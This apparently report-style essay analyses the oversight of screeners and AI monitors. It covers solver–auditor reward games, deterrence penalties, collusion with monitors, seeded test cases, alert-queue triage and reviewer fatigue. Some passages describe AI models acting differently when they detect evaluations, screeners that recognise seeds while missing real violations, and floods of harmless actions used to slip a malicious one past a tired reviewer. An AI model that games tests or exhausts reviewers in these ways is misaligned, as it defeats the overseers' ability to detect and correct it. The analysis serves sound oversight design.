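Agarwal and colleagues study this problem with two AI models that learn together. The solver answers questions and corresponds to the subject. The auditor decides which answers to check and corresponds to the screener. The solver receives r_A unless a check finds its answer misaligned, in which case it receives r_M. A misaligned answer also brings it a benefit of Ω, because ordinary training can reward a plausible wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty. If the auditor checks with probability a, the solver's advantage from an aligned answer is

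a(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The auditor receives r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for checking a sound one, and pays r_audit for every check. If a share b of answers is aligned, a check is worth

(1 − b)r_catch − b·r_fp − r_audit.

Setting both expressions to zero gives the equilibrium:

a = Ω/(r_A − r_M) and b = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

When Ω is 1 and r_A and r_M differ by 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. If the auditor gains 10 for catching a misaligned answer, loses 5 for a needless check and loses a further 1 on every check, then 60% of answers are aligned. As in the inspection game, a heavier penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often but doesn't change the share of aligned answers.

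Training may never settle at this equilibrium. When one model changes, the other's best strategy changes too, and models that learn in small steps can cycle indefinitely. An overseer would most like aligned answers and no checks, but that outcome is not an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the models close to it.

The cycle stops if there is always enough to catch. Even a solver that tries to comply makes mistakes, and the judge that delivers the verdicts can be wrong too. Let λ be the chance that a check of such a solver's answer still ends in a negative verdict. The auditor then gains by checking every answer if

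λ·r_catch > (1 − λ)r_fp + r_audit.

With the rewards above, λ has to exceed 40%. If a catch earned 100 points instead of 10, about 6% would be enough.

### Judging some of the unflagged answers

The same paper sketches a protocol that adds random review. The solver either abstains or submits an answer, which the auditor flags if it seems wrong. Every flagged answer goes to the judge, which may be a human, a debate between AI systems or some other evaluator that the two models do not control. Each unflagged answer goes to the judge with probability ρ. The draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model can see it.

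Rewards depend only on the flag and the judge's verdict. A flag can be right or wrong, and an unflagged answer that reaches the judge can be sound or a miss. A miss that the judge catches can lower both models' rewards, so the auditor cannot do well just by staying silent. The developer should not record unjudged answers as correct in later training data. Any estimate of the whole system's performance needs inverse-probability weighting.

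The protocol doesn't specify how large the penalty for a miss should be. Suppose a correct flag earns one point, a false flag loses one, and the overseer wants the screener to flag every case with at least a 10% chance of being a violation. Flagging a case at that threshold earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. With a miss penalty of m, not flagging it loses an average of 0.1 × ρ × m points, so ρm must be at least 8. At the running example's ρ of 0.51%, m must be at least about 1,580 points. With no miss penalty, the screener would flag only cases that are more likely than not to be violations.

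A penalty of that size is hard to use in training. The screener would go about 20 weeks between exposed misses and then receive a very large correction for a single case, and that case might be a reviewer's mistake.

### Why exposure does not guarantee deterrence

Under this protocol, the solver's advantage from compliance, which Agarwal and colleagues call the deterrence margin, is

(1 − 2ε)(r_A − r_M)(q_M κ_tp − q_A κ_fp) − Ω_t.

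Training favours compliance when the margin is positive. The table defines the terms and gives their values for the running example. The first, fifth and sixth values are assumptions, and Ω_t is the unit for the penalty.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Chance that an answer turns out the opposite of what the solver intended | 5% |
| r_A − r_M | What the solver loses by a negative verdict | To be found |
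| q_M | Chance that a violation reaches the judge | 80.1% |
| q_A | Chance that a sound answer reaches the judge | 1.6% |
| κ_tp | Chance that the judge condemns a violation it sees | 90% |
| κ_fp | Chance that the judge condemns a sound answer it sees | 2% |
| Ω_t | The solver's gain from a violation at time t | 1 |

The factor 1 − 2ε is 0.9 because switching from violating to complying lowers the solver's chance of an actual violation from 95% to 5%. The more often the solver makes honest mistakes, the less its choice affects the verdict. A violation leads to a penalty with probability q_M κ_tp, here 72%, and a sound answer does so with probability q_A κ_fp, here 0.03%. Only the difference between these probabilities deters violations, since a penalty that is equally likely in both cases gives the solver no reason to comply. With these values, the margin is positive if the penalty for a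 negative verdict is more than 1.54 times the solver's gain.

If the solver finds a route that the screener never flags, q_M falls to ρ. The chance of a penalty for a violation is then 0.46%, and the penalty for a negative verdict has to be about 262 times the gain. If the solver and the judge made no errors, it would have to be 197 times the gain. Random review still exposes some of these violations, but it deters them only if the developer can impose a penalty that large.

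A heavier penalty can strengthen the incentive to violate. Suppose the screener flags no violations on some route but flags more than about 22% of lawful cases. The judge then wrongly condemns lawful subjects more often than it condemns violators, who reach it only at random. This makes the third bracket negative, so increasing r_A − r_M makes violating more attractive. This can happen even if the judge is far more likely to condemn a violation than a sound answer among the cases it sees.

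Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a judge's accuracy on the answers it receives can differ from its accuracy on answers in general, and that all of these rates can drift as the models adapt.

### Experiments with changing rewards

The paper's experiments test changes to the rewards, not the protocol with random review. The solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or abstained. Hidden tests determined whether the program was correct, so the experiments did not need a fallible judge or a random sample.

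Training lasted 80 rounds. After each round, a control algorithm chose the next set of rewards from eight candidates, favouring those that had recently worked well but still trying the others. There were three main baselines:

- **Solver only:** the solver trained without an auditor and earned a point for each correct program.
- **Fixed binary:** both models trained with rewards of only zero or one.
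- **Fixed default:** both models trained throughout on one of the eight candidate sets.

A hallucination here is a wrong program that the solver submitted instead of abstaining. On problems held back from training, changing rewards reduced hallucinations from 61.9% of samples to 28.6%. That is 52% lower than the best baseline, fixed default, which ended at 59.8%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84% with fixed binary rewards, a reduction of 32%.

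Much of the improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems than the one trained with fixed binary rewards, but it chose sensibly when to abstain. When forced to answer, it failed 99% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 85% of all the problems. In another run, a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining skipped every LiveCodeBench problem, which removed its hallucinations but made it useless.

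Each main result comes from a single training run, and most of the gain came from the solver. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers generally did better, but auditors stopped improving after about a quarter of the run. The result therefore provides little evidence about how to improve a screener.

The fixed default run is more informative about screeners. At a checkpoint partway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs having become so common that the auditor had too little reason to inspect. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on the held-out problems were still wrong programs when the run ended.

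The rewards themselves probably contributed more. The auditor earned one point for catching a bug, but lost one for failing a correct program, 0.15 for writing a test that missed a bug, and two for writing an invalid test. It lost nothing for abstaining on a wrong program and earned 0.05 for abstaining on a correct one. An auditor that was unsure of its tests therefore did best by abstaining. Two of the other seven reward sets penalised abstaining on a wrong program, by 0.2 and 0.35 points. The hidden tests revealed every miss in those experiments, but if only 0.51% of misses were discovered, the larger penalty would average less than 0.002 points per miss.

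### Collusion and delegated monitoring

Economists found the same problem with human supervisors. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and bureaucracies* models a principal who relies on a supervisor's reports about an agent, but the agent can pay the supervisor to suppress them. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the supervisor at least as well for an incriminating report as the agent would for silence.

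*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. Raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe he may offer an auditor, so preventing collusion costs more. The shareholders therefore do not want the strongest possible deterrent, even if audits are free and punishments have no upper limit.

Suppose a violation in the running example earns $1,000. If the penalty is four times the gain, a subject about to be reported would pay up to $5,000 to avoid it. With the 196-fold penalty that the unflagged route requires, the subject would pay up to $197,000, and the overseer would have to offer the screener's operator at least as much for the flag. The overseer also can't limit this reward to dishonest operators, because it doesn't know who they are. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) shows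 that the principal may have to either pay honest and dishonest auditors alike for refusing bribes or accept that the dishonest ones will weaken deterrence.

Bribery can be harder when the subject does not know the operator's reward. In *Making corruption harder*, a principal randomly varies a monitor's incentives, so the agent does not know how large a bribe the monitor will require. If the reward for reporting the $5,000 case above is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $5,000, the subject's best single offer is $2,500. The operator refuses it half the time, even though the average reward is half of what would prevent all bribery. The paper finds that random incentives can help, depending on what the agent and the monitor already know that the principal does not.

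Subjects may use threats instead of bribes. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an agent who can retaliate against a monitor. If the principal acts on every report, the agent can tell from the principal's actions whether the monitor reported anything. Random review gives a human operator some protection, because a subject under review may not have been flagged at all, but a random review rate of 0.51% gives little protection.

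An automated screener has no financial incentives of its own, but the person who chooses its threshold may work for the firm under scrutiny. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a field experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much the repeat measurements, the part most like random review, achieved alone.

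AI developers are in a similar position to those plants. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that monitors built from a developer's own models are now often the main oversight of its internal AI agents. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims about the monitors' coverage, detection and trustworthiness.

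Delegating monitoring can be worthwhile for an overseer even when there is a risk of collusion. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) considers a principal and a supervisor who have equally good monitoring methods, keep what they observe private and cannot commit to monitoring. Delegation is more profitable because the principal can adjust incentives more precisely and can credibly promise wages that it could not promise if it did the monitoring itself. Collusion limits the second advantage, but the first is enough to keep delegation worthwhile. The result supports using a separate screener with its own rewards, but only if those rewards depend on something the overseer can check.

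### Planting violations

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains how to create something to check. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he can earn it without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to count either.

Ann's solution is to secretly remove money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

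Rahman calculates the payments for a monitor whose check costs one unit of effort. If the principal plants violations with probability 1 − μ, the monitor receives 1/μ for correctly reporting compliance and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting a planted violation. If the principal plants violations 2% of the time, these payments are 1.02 and 50. A monitor who checks and reports truthfully earns 0.98 × 1.02 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of effort. A monitor who skips the check and always gives the same report also earns 1 on average. Raising both payments by the same proportion therefore makes checking the better choice. As planted violations become rarer, the payment for finding one grows without limit.

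Investigators use the same idea in practice. Rahman mentions US government auditors who tested how carefully officials checked applications for Medicare billing numbers by obtaining some without proper documents, and airport inspectors who see images of bombs on their X-ray screens.

The equivalent for an automated screener is a seeded case, which has a known answer and enters the stream as if it were real. The overseer knows at once whether the screener missed it, without using any reviewers. Suppose the organisation adds 50 seeded violations a week to its 50 real ones, and the screener cannot tell them apart. The overseer then learns of about half of all misses, instead of 0.51%. The miss penalty can fall from about 1,580 points to 16 and still make the screener flag cases with a 10% chance of being a violation, real or seeded. Seeding also helps keep flagging from collapsing, because the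 screener has violations to find even when every real subject complies.

In Rahman's model of a firm, the owner plants a violation by secretly asking a worker to shirk. This wastes the worker's time, and the worker could warn the monitor. An overseer avoids both problems by inventing the whole case, as long as the screener's operator does not know which cases are invented. The overseer should remove these seeded cases after they are flagged and before they reach reviewers, or they would take up much of the week's review capacity. A screener trained on too many seeded cases would also treat violations as more common than they are and raise false flags.

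### When the screener can recognise a seed

If the screener flags 40 of 50 seeded violations, the 95% interval for its recall on violations of that kind runs from about 66% to 90%, a far more precise estimate than a week of random review could give. But this estimate applies to real violations only if the seeds resemble them, and the overseer can seed only the kinds of violation it has thought of.

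Seeds copied from past cases are realistic, but they would make the screener's recall look too high, because the screener flagged most of the violations the overseer knows about. Random review finds violations that the screener missed, but in the running example it finds fewer than three a year.

Invented seeds may differ from real cases in details their designers overlooked, such as the length of a customer's history. Training a screener on them could then teach it to recognise seeds rather than violations. Its recall on seeds would rise while its recall on real violations stayed the same or fell.

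AI models can behave differently when they know they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and few real tests are labelled so obviously. The model was also doing a task rather than screening others' work, but developers build screeners from similar models.

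Models often notice less obvious signs too. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

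For seeded cases, the difference in suspicion between tests and real work matters more than how often a model suspects a test. A screener that suspected every case equally would have no basis for treating seeds differently. One that suspected 96% of seeds and 5% of real cases of being tests could flag nearly all the seeds and miss most real violations.

Random review can reveal such a gap because it samples real cases. Suppose the screener flags 95% of seeds but only 40% of the 50 real violations each week. If its recall on real violations were also 95%, 12 weeks of random review would find an average of 0.15 missed violations, with a 1% chance of finding two or more. At 40% recall, the average is 1.8, and the chance of finding two or more is about 54%. An overseer who finds two should stop using the seeds as evidence of recall until the overseer knows how the screener distinguishes seeds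 from real violations.

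## Ordering the queue and keeping reviewers reliable

Even when a screener's flags are justified, there may be more of them than people can read. In the running example, staff can do 200 reviews a week and the screener flags 150 cases. If the number of flags rose to 250, some flagged cases would go unread even if the organisation stopped random review.

First come, first served is the simplest rule for such a queue. The backlog grows by 50 cases a week, and after 16 weeks a new flag waits four weeks for a reviewer. Suppose the organisation cannot act on a case after four weeks, perhaps because it has paid the claim and cannot recover the money. From week 16 on, a fifth of flagged cases expire unread, and reviewers reach the rest only just in time.

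### Why a fixed priority order fails

Another obvious rule, reviewing the most serious flags first, can leave whole kinds of attack unreviewed. Suricata, an open-source program that raises alerts about suspicious network traffic, gives every type of alert a fixed priority. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) ran it on recorded traffic that included attacks, and scaled up the false alarms from ten computers to imitate a larger network. This produced about 92,000 false alarms every half-hour, of which 48,000 had top priority. Analysts who had time for 1,000 reviews and followed the priorities would never reach the lower-priority alerts. Leaving aside alert types that never produced false alarms, four of the seven kinds of attack raised only lower-priority alerts, so an attacker could use any of those four without risk of an analyst reviewing the alerts.

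When false alarms fill the top of the queue, reviewers can't get to the alerts below, whether or not anyone caused the false alarms on purpose. Analysts may then cope in ways that create more blind spots. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts suppress whole groups of alerts, or skim the queue and rely on the software's severity scores. The survey cites one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks.

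*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that flags growing by a constant percentage always overtake a review capacity that grows by a constant amount, so steady hiring only delays the problem. If the 150 weekly flags grow by 3% a month, and each month the organisation adds enough staff for ten more reviews a week, flags exceed capacity after about four and a half years. Starting with twice the capacity delays this by about a year, while halving the growth rate delays it by almost ten years. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes imposing a cost, tied to the submitter's identity, on each case they submit beyond a normal number. This would also make deliberate floods expensive.

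### A random order with a cap for each type

Suppose the screener flags 200 large claims and 200 small ones in a week, and staff can review 200. If they always start with the large claims, they never review a small one. Suppose also that the loss from being caught equals the gain from a false large claim and is four times the gain from a false small one. The deterrence condition then requires a 50% review rate for large claims and 20% for small ones. Tossing a coin in secret each week to decide which type comes first deters both, because each type then has a 50% chance of review.

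The coin toss works less well when the number of claims varies. If 400 large claims arrive, staff can review only half of them in the weeks when large claims come first, and their average review rate falls to 25%. Staff review no small claims in those weeks. Capping the number of reviews for each type would leave some for the small claims.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, combined a random order with such caps. If each review takes the same time, the number of reviews for alert type t is

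n_t = min(reviews left when t's turn comes, cap for t, Z_t),

where Z_t is the number of type t alerts that day. The detection probability for a violation of that type is the average of n_t/Z_t over the possible orders and alert counts. Potential violators know the caps and the probability of each order, but not which order the auditor has drawn. They choose the violation with the highest average payoff, or none, and the auditor sets the caps and probabilities to make that payoff as low as possible. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when only one order is allowed, so the paper uses an approximate search.

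In a small artificial test, the auditor could do ten reviews a day and faced an average of 19 alerts of four types. The best policy capped each type at three reviews and chose at random among four orders for reviewing the types. The caps add up to 12, two more than the auditor could do, so the type that came last usually got one review instead of three. The type most valuable to violators came first 53% of the time and last 39% of the time.

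Yan and colleagues then used 28 working days of access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The medical center's software raised an alert when, for example, an employee opened the record of a neighbour or a co-worker. The seven alert types studied produced an average of about 420 alerts a day. In the paper's model, the policy deterred every potential violator with 90 or more audits a day. Always auditing the most valuable alert type first did very poorly, because violators could predict which types the auditor would not reach. Choosing the caps at random and then finding the best order for them was usually the strongest of the simpler rules, but it was still much worse than the full method. The results were similar on a set of 1,000 credit applications.

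These comparisons used real alerts but simulated violators, who were fully rational and whose payoffs the researchers made up. The model also assumes that violators cannot change the number of alerts, which Yan and colleagues consider realistic for a hospital. Where subjects can submit unlimited cases, a cap limits the effect of a flood to one alert type, but the review rate within that type still falls.

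*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, added a warning, shown before an employee opens a record, that the access may be investigated. The warning works much like announcing which categories of case staff will review. If auditors can check 10% of alerts but deterrence requires 20%, the system can warn a random half of the employees who trigger an alert, and auditors can check 20% of those and none of the others. Violators who see the warning back out, so audits that would otherwise deter nobody prevent half the violations. The warnings may also frighten honest staff away from records they need, a harm included in the model. In simulations using more than 10 million accesses from the same hospital, the auditor did consistently better with warnings than without.

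### A policy trained against an adapting attacker

Fixed caps don't adjust to what is already in the queue. Tong and colleagues trained a policy that divides the reviews according to how many alerts of each type are waiting. Their simulated attacker knows this policy, sees the whole queue and adapts in every period, while the defender sees only the number of alerts of each type.

The method starts with a simple policy for the attacker and another for the defender. In each round, it trains a neural network to find each side's best reply to the other, adds the replies to each side's list of policies, and computes the equilibrium mix of the listed policies. It stops when neither side gains from another reply, which took fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments. The defender ends up choosing at random among several policies, so the attacker cannot predict exactly what analysts will inspect.

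In the model, analysts stop an attack by inspecting any one of its alerts, so some attacks are much easier to find than others. In the Suricata data, a password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type with about 7,200 false alarms per half-hour. Ten random reviews of that type have a 79% chance of finding the attack. A website attack raised six alerts of a type with 1,600 false alarms, and ten random reviews of that type have only a 4% chance of finding it. Suricata gives both types the same priority.

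The trained policy did 50% better than dividing reviews equally among alert types, which did much better than following Suricata's priorities. When the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could carry out, performance fell by only about 5%. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives. One alternative chose an order and a number of reviews for each type, like the 2018 hospital method. It did 8% to 13% better than the trained policy against a greedy attacker, who picked the most damaging frauds. But a more careful attacker could exploit it, so the choice depends partly on how sophisticated the overseer expects subjects to be.

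Later research has rarely tested triage in this way. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening from 2015 to 2026, including 26 on triage, and found that few considered an attacker who adapts. Only nine used real alerts from a security centre or observed a system in operation. The evidence against fixed priorities is therefore strong in models, but nobody has shown how much a randomised queue would improve a working security centre.

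### Whether load reduces coverage or judgement

A long queue can leave cases unread and make people read less carefully. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, separated the two effects in a simulation of disaster triage. AI models allocated scarce hospital beds, and other AI models audited the decisions. Each patient was paired with another who had identical medical needs but differed in one trait, such as nationality, so unequal treatment within a pair revealed bias.

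Without a limit on audits, the auditors reviewed every biased decision and caught 81.6% of them. When they could do only one review per time step and took cases in order of arrival, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions. They caught 85.7% of those they reviewed, and the difference between the two catch rates was well within chance.

Arslan then moved riskier decisions to the front of the queue. These were refusals and decisions whose written reasons mentioned a protected trait. This raised coverage to 91.7% with the same number of audits. The samples were small, as the coverage percentages match 21 of 32 biased decisions for the first-come queue and 22 of 24 for the risk-based one. The share of biased decisions caught rose from 56% to 79%, but this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

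Nobody in the simulation adapted to the new order. A decision-maker who learned how the queue was ordered could send biased decisions to the back by leaving the trait out of the written reasons. A risk-based order therefore works best if the overseer reserves some reviews for cases picked at random from the rest of the queue.

The auditors were also copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that handled each case in a separate call and could not get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead assumes that a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions does get tired. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A guard scores 125 actions, most of them dangerous, and escalates those above a threshold. Escalating 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous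 ones through, because the guard misses some and the tired reviewer approves others, while escalating every action lets 57% through.

The same assumption makes floods of harmless actions more dangerous. Suppose an attacker sends 50 harmless actions to hide a malicious one that follows. If the guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions, the reviewer has already done about 44 reviews when the malicious one arrives, and approves it 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and rejects the malicious action. At that lower rate, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

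Turan's result comes from a model, not a study of people. In the model, more escalation eventually does harm because Turan assumes that reviewers' accuracy falls steeply with load. No experiment has measured how accuracy changes with load for people who review agents' actions. The best escalation rate of 64% also depends on a set of actions in which two-thirds were dangerous, so it is no guide for a stream where violations are rare.

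A heavy workload can reduce scrutiny even when reviewers aren't tired. In *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so reviewers in a congested system choose to check fewer AI outputs. An overseer should not assume that reviewers' accuracy stays constant. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes that assumption in its model of when to escalate, and leaves fatigue under a backlog to future work.

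### Rare violations and automated advice

Experiments on people give better evidence that accuracy depends on what is in the queue. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a drop in false accusations can be a sign that reviewers have become less likely to report anything.

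Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the service's radiologists had during normal work. A test session full of violations will therefore make reviewers look more accurate than they are on the job.

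Reviewers' reliability also depends on how long they have been working. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* traces research on this effect to radar operators in the Second World War, whose detection declined within a 30-minute session. The decline is steeper when cases arrive quickly and the signs are faint, as is true of much random review.

Automated advice can also distort reviewers' verdicts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise research showing that people accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and agree more often if they see the suggestions before forming their own view. This is a position paper with no new experiment. *The message matters* found that changing how software presented its recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers.

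Reviewers who deferred to the screener would confirm some of its false flags and clear some violations because it had not flagged them. If they wrongly confirmed a tenth of the 110 false flags in the running example, the screener's precision would appear to be 34% instead of 27%. Retraining on those verdicts would reinforce the screener's mistakes.

Random cases should therefore look the same to reviewers as flagged ones. If reviewers could tell them apart, they would know that only about one random case in 1,000 was a violation, and the missing flag could reassure them. In a mixed queue of 150 flagged and 50 random cases, about 20% are violations. That is only slightly below the 27% among flagged cases alone, so mixing has little downside. Mixing also makes reviewers' accuracy more equal on the two kinds of case, as the formula for detection probability assumes.

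Hiding the flag from reviewers also hides the screener's reasons, and those reasons may help them find a violation. A reviewer can give one verdict before seeing the reasons and another after. If the verdicts change mostly on false flags, the reasons are misleading reviewers. Reviewers will still guess that some cases were flagged, because some flagged cases look suspicious to anyone.

### Planted cases for reviewers

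Many countries require airports to test their security officers with planted threats. Software inserts a stored image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and tells an officer who spots it that it was a test. Officers whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that the images also let officers see threats more often and give them feedback that real threats almost never provide.

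The evidence that planted cases improve detection is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the planted ones, and whether it depends on feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planted cases are therefore better established as a way to test reviewers than as a way to improve their detection.

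Planted violations that test reviewers take up review time, unlike the seeded cases that test a screener. Suppose the organisation plants ten a week. If reviewers have caught 96 of the 120 after 12 weeks, their accuracy on such cases is probably between 72% and 87%. If the ten reviews came out of random review, only 40 of the 50 random reviews each week would go to real cases. Accuracy would then have to rise from 80% to 100% to keep the same probability of detecting violations the screener didn't flag. The organisation should instead take the time from reviewing low-scoring flags, or plant fewer cases and wait longer for an accuracy estimate.

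Testing reviewers also takes fewer planted cases than keeping them alert does. Evans and colleagues inserted their cases slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. If an overseer plants many violations to keep reviewers alert, any accuracy measurement will reflect a queue where violations are more common, and reviewers' accuracy may fall once the planting stops.

### How accuracy changes the guarantee

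The table shows the smallest penalty that deters in the running example, assuming the same accuracy on flagged and random cases.

| Reviewer accuracy (s) | Smallest L/g with 80% recall | Smallest L/g on the unflagged route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 218 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 245 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 280 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 393 |

At 80% accuracy, the required penalty on the unflagged route rises from 196 to about 245 times the gain, and it takes 889 random reviews instead of 711 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 40 hidden violations. If Wolfe's laboratory figures applied, labelling the random cases would reduce accuracy on them to 70% or less and raise the required penalty to at least 280 times the gain. In a mixed queue, the required penalty would be at most about 234 times the gain. Reading files differs from searching images, so these figures only indicate how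 much presentation could matter.

The effects of unread cases and poor judgement multiply. If staff read only 65.6% of the random cases drawn, as in Arslan's overloaded queue, and recognise 80% of the violations in them, the ratio rises to about 374. The overseer therefore needs to track both the share of cases read and the share of violations recognised.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
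|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Cases wait longer or expire unread | A brief surge |
| Time per case | It falls in busy weeks or late in a shift | Easier cases or more experienced staff |
| Override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject | It falls although the screener has not changed | More real violations among the flags |
| Detection of seeded cases at real load | It falls as the queue grows | Harder seeded cases |

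Ndichu and colleagues recommend two similar measures: the share of alerts left undecided and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The overseer can use seeded cases to measure the fall in accuracy if it records when each case reached a reviewer.

The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. In the running example, perfect reviewers would override 73% of the flags, because 110 of the 150 are false. A fall to 50% could mean that the screener has improved or that reviewers have started to confirm flags automatically. A second reviewer can distinguish these explanations by rereading a random sample of the items whose flags were confirmed, without seeing the flag or the first verdict.

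## Judging three working schemes

The nuclear cameras, tax audits and coding agents from the opening examples are all in use, and the same five questions apply to each. What must the scheme detect? Who knows the rule? Do people review a random sample of unflagged cases, and at what rate? How does the overseer measure misses? What happens after a detection? Only some of the answers are public. A practice may exist even if no public document describes it, and a nuclear inspectorate has good reasons to keep its methods secret.

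### Surveillance cameras in nuclear plants

Euratom inspectors visit nuclear installations regularly, and cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors in Luxembourg review the footage to confirm that operators use nuclear material as declared and divert none of it. The EU has about 100 nuclear power plants and many more fuel installations, which produce thousands of hours of video, according to the Joint Research Centre.

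The centre's AI tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, produces a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) describe each model as combining a general vision model with a small classifier that makes one yes-or-no decision. To save labelling work, the tool uses active learning, which selects the images whose labels would improve the model most, and label propagation, which copies a label to similar images. In *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain that installations differ too much for one model to work for all of them, and that the footage is too sensitive to send to outside contractors for labelling.

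Each model is trained quickly on limited data, then tested at length with the inspectors. The Joint Research Centre reports that the tool can cut the events for manual review from 700 in six months to 11 "while still spotting everything that matters". The technical paper covers a validation campaign at the inspectorates, but neither its abstract nor the centre's announcement gives a miss rate. The training labels could not be used to estimate one, because active learning does not pick images at random.

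The announcement mentions no human review of the other 689 events. If inspectors doubled their work by reviewing 11 of these at random, they would have a 1.6% chance of finding a single missed relevant event. If the tool had missed ten, they would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 179 random reviews, by the IAEA's sample-size formula. Including the 11 flagged events, inspectors would then review 190 events in six months, still 73% fewer than if they reviewed all 700.

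Because each camera has its own models, a good result at one camera is weak evidence about another. Suppose 100 installations each had 689 unflagged events, and inspectors reviewed 11 at each without finding a miss. Pooling the reviews would give an upper bound of about two missed events per installation on average, but the 11 reviews at any one installation would give an upper bound of about 160. Newly trained models should therefore get more random review than those with a long record.

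The 700 events are probably a selection too. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes motion detection as the usual way to find activity in safeguards footage. If a motion detector produced the 700, reviewing all of them would reveal nothing about footage where it detected no movement.

Misses are less dangerous here than they would be elsewhere, for two reasons. Removing spent fuel normally requires moving a heavy cask, so the models can use that movement as a sign of diversion. Inspectors also still visit the installations, so they may still detect a diversion that the cameras missed.

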